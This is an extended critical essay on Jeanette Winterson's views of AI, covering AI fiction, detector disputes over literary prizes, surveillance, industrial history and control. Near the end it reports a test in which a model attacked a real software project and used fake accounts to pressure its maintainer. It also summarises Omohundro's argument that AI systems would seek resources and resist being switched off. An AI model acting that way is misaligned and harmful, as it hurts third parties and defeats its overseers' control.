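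Winterson's dates are wrong by most of a century. The earliest surviving photograph from nature dates from the 1820s, and Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839. Cheap photographic portraits were common well before Picasso's birth in 1881. The painters who lost their livelihoods were mostly miniaturists of the 1840s and 1850s, some of whom became photographers. The photographer Brassaï did record Picasso saying that photography had liberated painting, but by then the medium was about a hundred years old and Picasso was famous.

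The general pattern she describes is real, though she dates it too late. Photography did take over much of the portrait trade, and painters did move towards things a camera couldn't do. But the comparison fails in two other ways. Photography didn't depend on thousands of portraits by the painters it would replace, as language models depend on existing writing. And a photograph is a different kind of object from a painting, so painters could turn to work that photography couldn't match. A language model produces prose, the same material the novelist works in, and can imitate experimental prose as readily as the conventional kind. Altman's model started with metafiction, which Winterson has been writing since the 1980s, rather than conventional fiction.

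She also predicted that AI would eliminate much of the work in the middle, leaving work for people at the top and bottom, and said that this would be a problem only if nobody shared the money. For writing, the first half of the prediction is plausible. Michel thinks models can already replace skimmable prose that was never meant to be good. But few writers begin at the top, and many learn by doing middling work and live on it while they improve. A basic income would replace their wages, but they would still lose that way of learning.

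### The text or the life behind it

Joanne Harris, who wrote *Chocolat*, rejects the comparison with earlier inventions altogether. In *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*, she argues that the printing press, the word processor and the record player helped more people to read, write and hear music, while generative AI takes artists' work, often without consent, and replaces the artists with the result. She says the average professional author earns less than £7,000 a year, and that illustrators, translators, copy editors and audiobook narrators are already losing jobs. She also fears that programs trained largely on the words of a privileged majority will drown out voices that had only just begun to reach readers.

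These complaints rest on Harris's view that art is a way of sharing lived experience. She says the first person to draw on a cave wall was telling other people, "I WAS HERE." She expects AI's work to get better but thinks it will remain a simulation of life. Pointing out that machines are improving therefore doesn't answer her argument, which depends little on her description of AI art as predictable and mediocre.

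Harris and Winterson disagree about whether the value of a piece of writing depends only on the text or partly on the life behind it. If only the text matters, a moving story by Altman's model is worth no less because the model never lost anyone. But if the life behind it counts too, two identical stories can differ in value, as a letter from a friend differs from a perfect forgery. Winterson leans towards the text. She wrote in the *Guardian* that good writing moves us and lets us live beyond our own experience, but she also wrote there that humans will always want to read what other humans have to say, which is close to Harris's view.

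Chakrabarty and colleagues had three AI models and writers trained on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between pairs of excerpts without knowing the source. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. For writing quality, their odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. The general readers leaned towards the AI, and for them the same ratio was 1.82.

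The researchers next trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, for 30 of the 50. Now both groups preferred the machine.

| Readers | Chance of choosing the AI excerpt for quality | Chance of choosing it for closeness to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 58% | 74% |
| General | 70% | 80% |

The median cost was $81 per author. The result is strong evidence about short passages, and current models may well do better, since those tested dated from 2024. It is weaker evidence about novels, and the human writers were at a disadvantage because they had to imitate someone else's voice instead of using their own. The result also strengthens Winterson's case for paying artists, because training the models on particular authors' books reversed the expert readers' judgment.

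A more recent comparison, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), used whole stories. Human judges who didn't know the source rated AI and human stories about equally on most of 11 aspects of creativity. The AI stories did significantly better on two, elaboration and authenticity, and the second result is awkward for Cave's argument.

These experiments can't decide between Harris and Winterson, who disagree about whether it matters who made a work, because a blind test hides that information. Other studies add a label crediting a person or AI. In one, summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the label credited AI. That could be prejudice or a reasonable interest in who is speaking to us. In *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author*, a podcast episode from October 2026,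 Prospect asked listeners whether they would care if AI had written their favourite novel.

Literary prizes faced a version of that question in 2026. In May the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, soon posted that, in "a Turing Test of sorts", a wholly AI-generated story appeared to have won. The detection program Pangram flagged Nazir's story and two other winners' stories as at least partly AI-written, according to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026). The Commonwealth Foundation examined drafts, notes and timestamped documents, found that the regional winners hadn't used AI, and gave Nazir the overall prize, chosen from 7,806 entries. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth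 Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) also reports that the magazine *Granta* stopped publishing the winners.

In October, *The Atlantic* made a similar accusation against Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, who had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers spent a month examining his drafts and timestamps, established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and upheld the award, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). In France, the Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after an investigation, though Orélien denied using AI.

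All the accused writers were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the pattern racism. Early detectors did often mistake the English of non-native writers for a machine's, but NPR points out that most studies of Pangram haven't found that fault. *The Atlantic* defended itself by saying Pangram had scored all 25 earlier Caine winners as human. Still, a detector only estimates authorship from the finished text, while drafts and timestamps record how someone wrote it, so the Commonwealth and Caine inquiries had better evidence. Detectors can also miss machine writing. In Chakrabarty's experiment, Pangram caught 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3% of those from the models trained on a single author.

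The words of the winning stories did not change, and only their origin was in dispute. A prize could investigate simply out of fairness to the other entrants, so the inquiries don't prove Harris right. But Kundizeza, defending "The Blue Fighter", told Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, that the story came from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse.

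## Her optimism, and the risks she did and did not take seriously

### Hope from human failure

Winterson's welcome for a chatbot's short story is part of a broader optimism about AI, which puzzled Walsh. In their UNSW Sydney conversation, after they had discussed the misery of the early factories, he asked why she was so hopeful. She joked that it was a mental illness, then said that only optimism had got her through her own life and that humanity had "always just about got through". Neither reason is strong, because we seldom hear from optimists who failed, and every species that still exists has survived so far.

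Her main argument starts from human failure. She told Walsh that people would go on murdering each other and wrecking the place even if they gave up all their technology, so a mind without human appetites might be worth trying. She had made the same case in 2023 in the programme for *Free Your Mind*, a stage version of *The Matrix* in Manchester. Winterson wrote in *The Future of Us* that people are hostile chimps rather than community-minded bonobos, and that their best chance is to work with AI.

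She also believes that people can change how they live. Society is "propositional", she told Marketplace, meaning that people made up its rules and can make up different ones. In Sydney she applied this to poverty, saying she didn't think scarcity was necessary. But people won't necessarily change an arrangement just because they can. She knows this. When Walsh called the weekend a gift of the Industrial Revolution, she corrected him and said it was hard won.

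On Marketplace she added that a doom-laden approach helps bring about disaster, because people who expect collapse go along with it. That is true of fatalism, but fear can also make people act. Alarm about the ozone layer led governments to agree in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying it.

Her optimism has always been conditional. In her 2022 TED talk, *Is humanity smart enough to survive itself?*, she asked whether people are smart enough to survive how smart they are. In November 2023, she, Evaristo and colleagues considered AI's threats as well as its possibilities in the *Guardian* article *‘It is a beast that needs to be tamed’*. A month later she told The Irish Times that the technological future is "not all death and dystopia", wording that does not rule out either.

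### Who controls the technology

Winterson worries most about who runs AI. She told The Irish Times that a small, secretive group controls it and releases only the information it wants to. In Sydney she called this group a "secretive cabal" and a high priesthood of a few men, and said everyone else was reduced to passive consumers. She said even researchers like Walsh no longer knew what Sam Altman was doing.

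Walsh was only a little worried. He said that about 10,000 people have a PhD in AI, they still exchange ideas, and he could recreate ChatGPT if he had Altman's billions. On his account the barrier is money rather than secrecy, but that still leaves a few companies in charge. ArtsJournal's *Jeanette Winterson Is Worried About AI* (2019) shows that Winterson had also worried about money. It quotes her rejecting the idea that everyone benefits from new technology in time. By then, she said, the technology will have changed "and the rich will control it completely".

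Her liveliest examples of surveillance come from the smart home. On Marketplace she imagined a fridge that locks her out on a diet day, a bed that reports on her sleep to her doctor, and a car that won't start if she misses a payment. American lenders had already been fitting devices for years that could stop borrowers from starting their cars. She told Cripps that surveillance was "the dark side of AI", and that people would accept each small step and might then find it too late to go back.

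There is less evidence for her claim that Siri and Alexa overhear people talking about dining room chairs and then show them adverts for chairs. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University tested more than 17,000 Android apps and found none that secretly switched on the microphone. Advertisers can often use people's searches and purchases to guess what they want. But she had good reason to distrust Alexa. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle American charges that it had kept children's voice recordings and failed to delete them when parents asked.

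*The Future of Us* lists health, recruitment, social security and policing as areas where algorithms have treated people unfairly. Winterson blames both the data and "the goals we set for the machines". A 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues shows why the goals matter. They studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program used the predicted cost of treatment as a measure of illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. More data of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. On Marketplace, Winterson said one benefit of such failures is that they show people their own prejudices.

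In her 2019 exchange with O'Connell, Winterson feared that women could become second-class citizens again because so few were involved in AI. At a recent Oxford conference called 100 Brilliant Women in AI, she had felt as much despair as optimism. People from Microsoft, Google and Deloitte talked about stakeholders and market solutions. So hiring more women would not satisfy her if the companies kept the same goals.

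She also blames men for the way chatbots invent answers. Researchers usually call this hallucination, but in Sydney she proposed "machinesplaining", after Rebecca Solnit's essay about men who explain things to women. She said that a man will answer any question to save face, and that men programmed the machines. Walsh agreed that the confident tone was a design choice, since a chatbot could say it was too unsure to answer. In 2025 OpenAI researchers blamed the tests used to evaluate language models. Most of these tests award points for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Winterson's joke is unfair to the programmers, but she is right that companies could do something about the problem.

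On Marketplace she described sexbots as a new technology on "the old platform of gender, money and power". She exaggerated the size of the trade when she said that most of the money in friendly robotics was going to household helpers or sexbots. Investors have since put far more into humanoid robots for factories and warehouses. The sexism she feared has spread through software instead. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating the social network X after users used its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images.

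The one subject Winterson told Walsh she was not optimistic about was social media's effect on the young. She said Mark Zuckerberg "and co" had already done so much damage that it might be too late to repair. The evidence is less settled than she suggests. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it recognised that some young people are harmed.

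She also complained that politicians hadn't intervened. Walsh thought they were waking up. Six months before the two spoke in Sydney, Australia's parliament had already passed a law banning under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law took effect in December 2025.

### The lesson of Manchester

Winterson was born in Manchester and draws her argument about jobs from its factories. In her example, an owner buys a machine that does the work of eight men, puts seven out of work and pays the eighth half his wages, then wonders why people are starving and want to smash the machine. She dislikes school history that calls this progress, when the average life in Manchester lasted 30 years and ten people might share a basement.

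Economic history largely supports her. Robert Allen compared estimates for Britain between 1780 and 1840 and found that output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 12%. Her figure for life expectancy is also roughly right, but it is low because many babies died, and people who reached adulthood usually lived well beyond 30.

Some of her details are wrong. Lord Byron spoke against the 1812 bill that made breaking machines punishable by death, but he was not the only person in Parliament to oppose it. Winterson also quotes the novelist Elizabeth Gaskell as saying, after visiting a Manchester factory, that she had seen hell and it was white. The line comes from the BBC's 2004 adaptation of Gaskell's *North and South*.

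Winterson objects to factory work more for its repetitive drudgery than for its long hours. Farm labourers had worked twelve-hour days too, she said, but their work was varied and outdoors, while factory workers needed time off because theirs was so repetitive. She hopes AI will remove that kind of work, along with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", in which people can find no meaning. Walsh mentioned trials of a four-day week that left people happier and just as productive. But he warned that AI would disrupt work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and much faster, because a company can release a new model to a billion customers overnight.

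Winterson expected job losses to fall mainly on the middle of the workforce, but the first seem to have fallen on young workers. Economists at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected.

### What she would do about it

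Winterson discusses remedies only briefly. She told O'Connell, "We need regulation", and said that people need reflection even more. She told The Irish Times that the conversation should move away from the "tech bros" and into the mainstream. In Sydney she supported a universal basic income and a society where "we share the goodies", and told the audience to go to Walsh's office and lobby him.

She doesn't say in any of these conversations what the law should forbid, who would enforce it, how to pay for a basic income, or how the public would gain a say in decisions that private companies make. Governments and companies disagree about these questions, though a novelist doesn't have to draft legislation.

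Her own precautions are more specific. On Marketplace she said she shuts down her phone and computer at about nine at night, won't use Siri or Alexa, and heats her house with wood she chops herself. She admitted that most people can't live like that. She thinks the future lies in cities, including smart ones, and said she was torn.

### Whether AI would need controlling

Winterson has said less, and been less consistent, about the danger from AI itself. In 2019 she asked why a superintelligence would keep creatures like us. In *The Future of Us* she wrote that removing humans would solve most of the planet's problems, and added, "Don't blame the machines if they do just that." In December 2023 she told The Irish Times that people should use AI "while it is in our control", because nobody knew how long that would last. But in Sydney in May 2025 she dismissed alignment and treated human values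 as the bigger problem.

A mind without human vices doesn't necessarily have good aims, even if nobody can bribe it with yachts. A thermostat, for example, is neither greedy nor kind. A land grab doesn't require greed either. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. A system built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use more computers, and therefore more electricity and land, without wanting to be rich.

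An AI trained on human data may have those vices too. Winterson wrote in *The Future of Us* that the dystopias people fear are amplified versions of their own behaviour. If she is right, an AI left to itself might amplify the behaviour she wants to escape.

Her best reply builds on the lesson she draws from *Frankenstein*: a new mind needs an education, and people who behave as badly as we do make poor teachers. *The Future of Us* asks how we can teach machines not to dominate when we admire winners who wipe out their rivals. This is a serious problem, but it is a reason to take more care over alignment. Winterson came close to agreeing later in the Sydney conversation, when she said that people can't control AI but wondered how they might influence it to become "more what most of humanity wants".

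But teaching may not be enough. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test that July, an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

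The institute reported that the original attack did no harm. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and newer models attacked less, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the model attacked without any promise of wealth, and even though it could say what was wrong.

By then the leaders of the AI companies were expressing more worry about control in public than Winterson had in Sydney. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

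These proposals include detail that Winterson's lack, but they come from the small group she distrusts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Winterson's worry about who controls AI applies to the companies' safety proposals as well as their products.

### What the critics made of it

Most of the published criticism is about *12 Bytes* rather than Winterson's talks. In her *New Statesman* review, *Jeanette Winterson's vision of the future of AI is messianic*, Johanna Thomas-Corr (2021) called Winterson "never boring" but unconvincing. She accused Winterson of falling for the industry's hype and spreading it, and thought the book blurred the distinction between existing AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task that a person can. She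 wrote that Winterson's own examples of greedy and unethical technology firms cast doubt on the book's optimism.

Thomas-Corr's scepticism about the technology has dated. She cited a comparison between AI's brainpower and an earthworm's, and wrote that the smartest computers could excel only at a narrow selection of tasks. General-purpose models now write software and prove theorems. Her point about the firms has lasted better, because their conduct matters more as their systems become more capable.

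She also called Winterson's optimism about AGI "performative and insincere". The Sydney talk doesn't support that, since Winterson made fun of her own hopefulness there and described its limits. "Messianic" is fairer, because Winterson told Walsh that AI might be humanity's "evolutionary destiny", although in 2019 she had complained to O'Connell about people who look to politics for a saviour.

John Keane (2025), in *A Dozen More Bytes*, praised the book as "daringly fresh" but found little in it about democracy. He said Winterson writes that accountability matters but doesn't explain how to hold powerful people to account. He also objected to talk of "humans" as if everyone were in charge of AI, when powerful states and companies direct the research.

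Keane's objection also weakens the argument Winterson made in Sydney. A non-human mind might look like a way out if humanity as a whole has failed, but if the failure lies with particular governments and companies, an AI they own is unlikely to be one. Winterson is clearer about this in her talks than Keane found her in the book, and she names Zuckerberg and Altman. But in Sydney she still went from "we're a mess" to bringing in AI without saying whose AI it would be.

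Keane also criticised the book for not discussing military robots. Winterson didn't discuss them in Sydney either, where she mentioned Gaza and Ukraine only as evidence against human values. The omission was odd in a conversation with Walsh, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. Keane described AI robots as "still actually quite dumb", which was a poor guide to where AI was heading, but his democratic argument doesn't depend on that claim.

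Other reviewers enjoyed her optimism. In *The AI future is rosy* (The Spectator Australia, 2021), the reviewer was glad that she didn't just denounce modern technology, and found it hard to imagine how a true AI could be worse than us. But it isn't so hard to imagine, because human tyrants grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey them, while a machine might have neither weakness.

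In *Freewheeling Futures*, an essay for the *Sydney Review of Books*, Patrick Allington wanted to share Winterson's hopes but thought they came more from choice than from evidence. He compared *12 Bytes* with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which covers the mining, energy and labour behind the technology. Winterson told Cripps that AI was "a very positive tool" for saving the planet, and there is nothing in the published interview about AI's own environmental impact.

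Allington also asked how people would replace competition with cooperation, beyond programming AI to be compassionate and hoping it complies. Ash, who wrote warmly about the Oxford event, had a similar doubt about the book. She thought the compassion it depends on becomes less likely with each technological leap. Allington agreed with Winterson that stories can change how people live, but pointed out that Zuckerberg's stories are powerful too.
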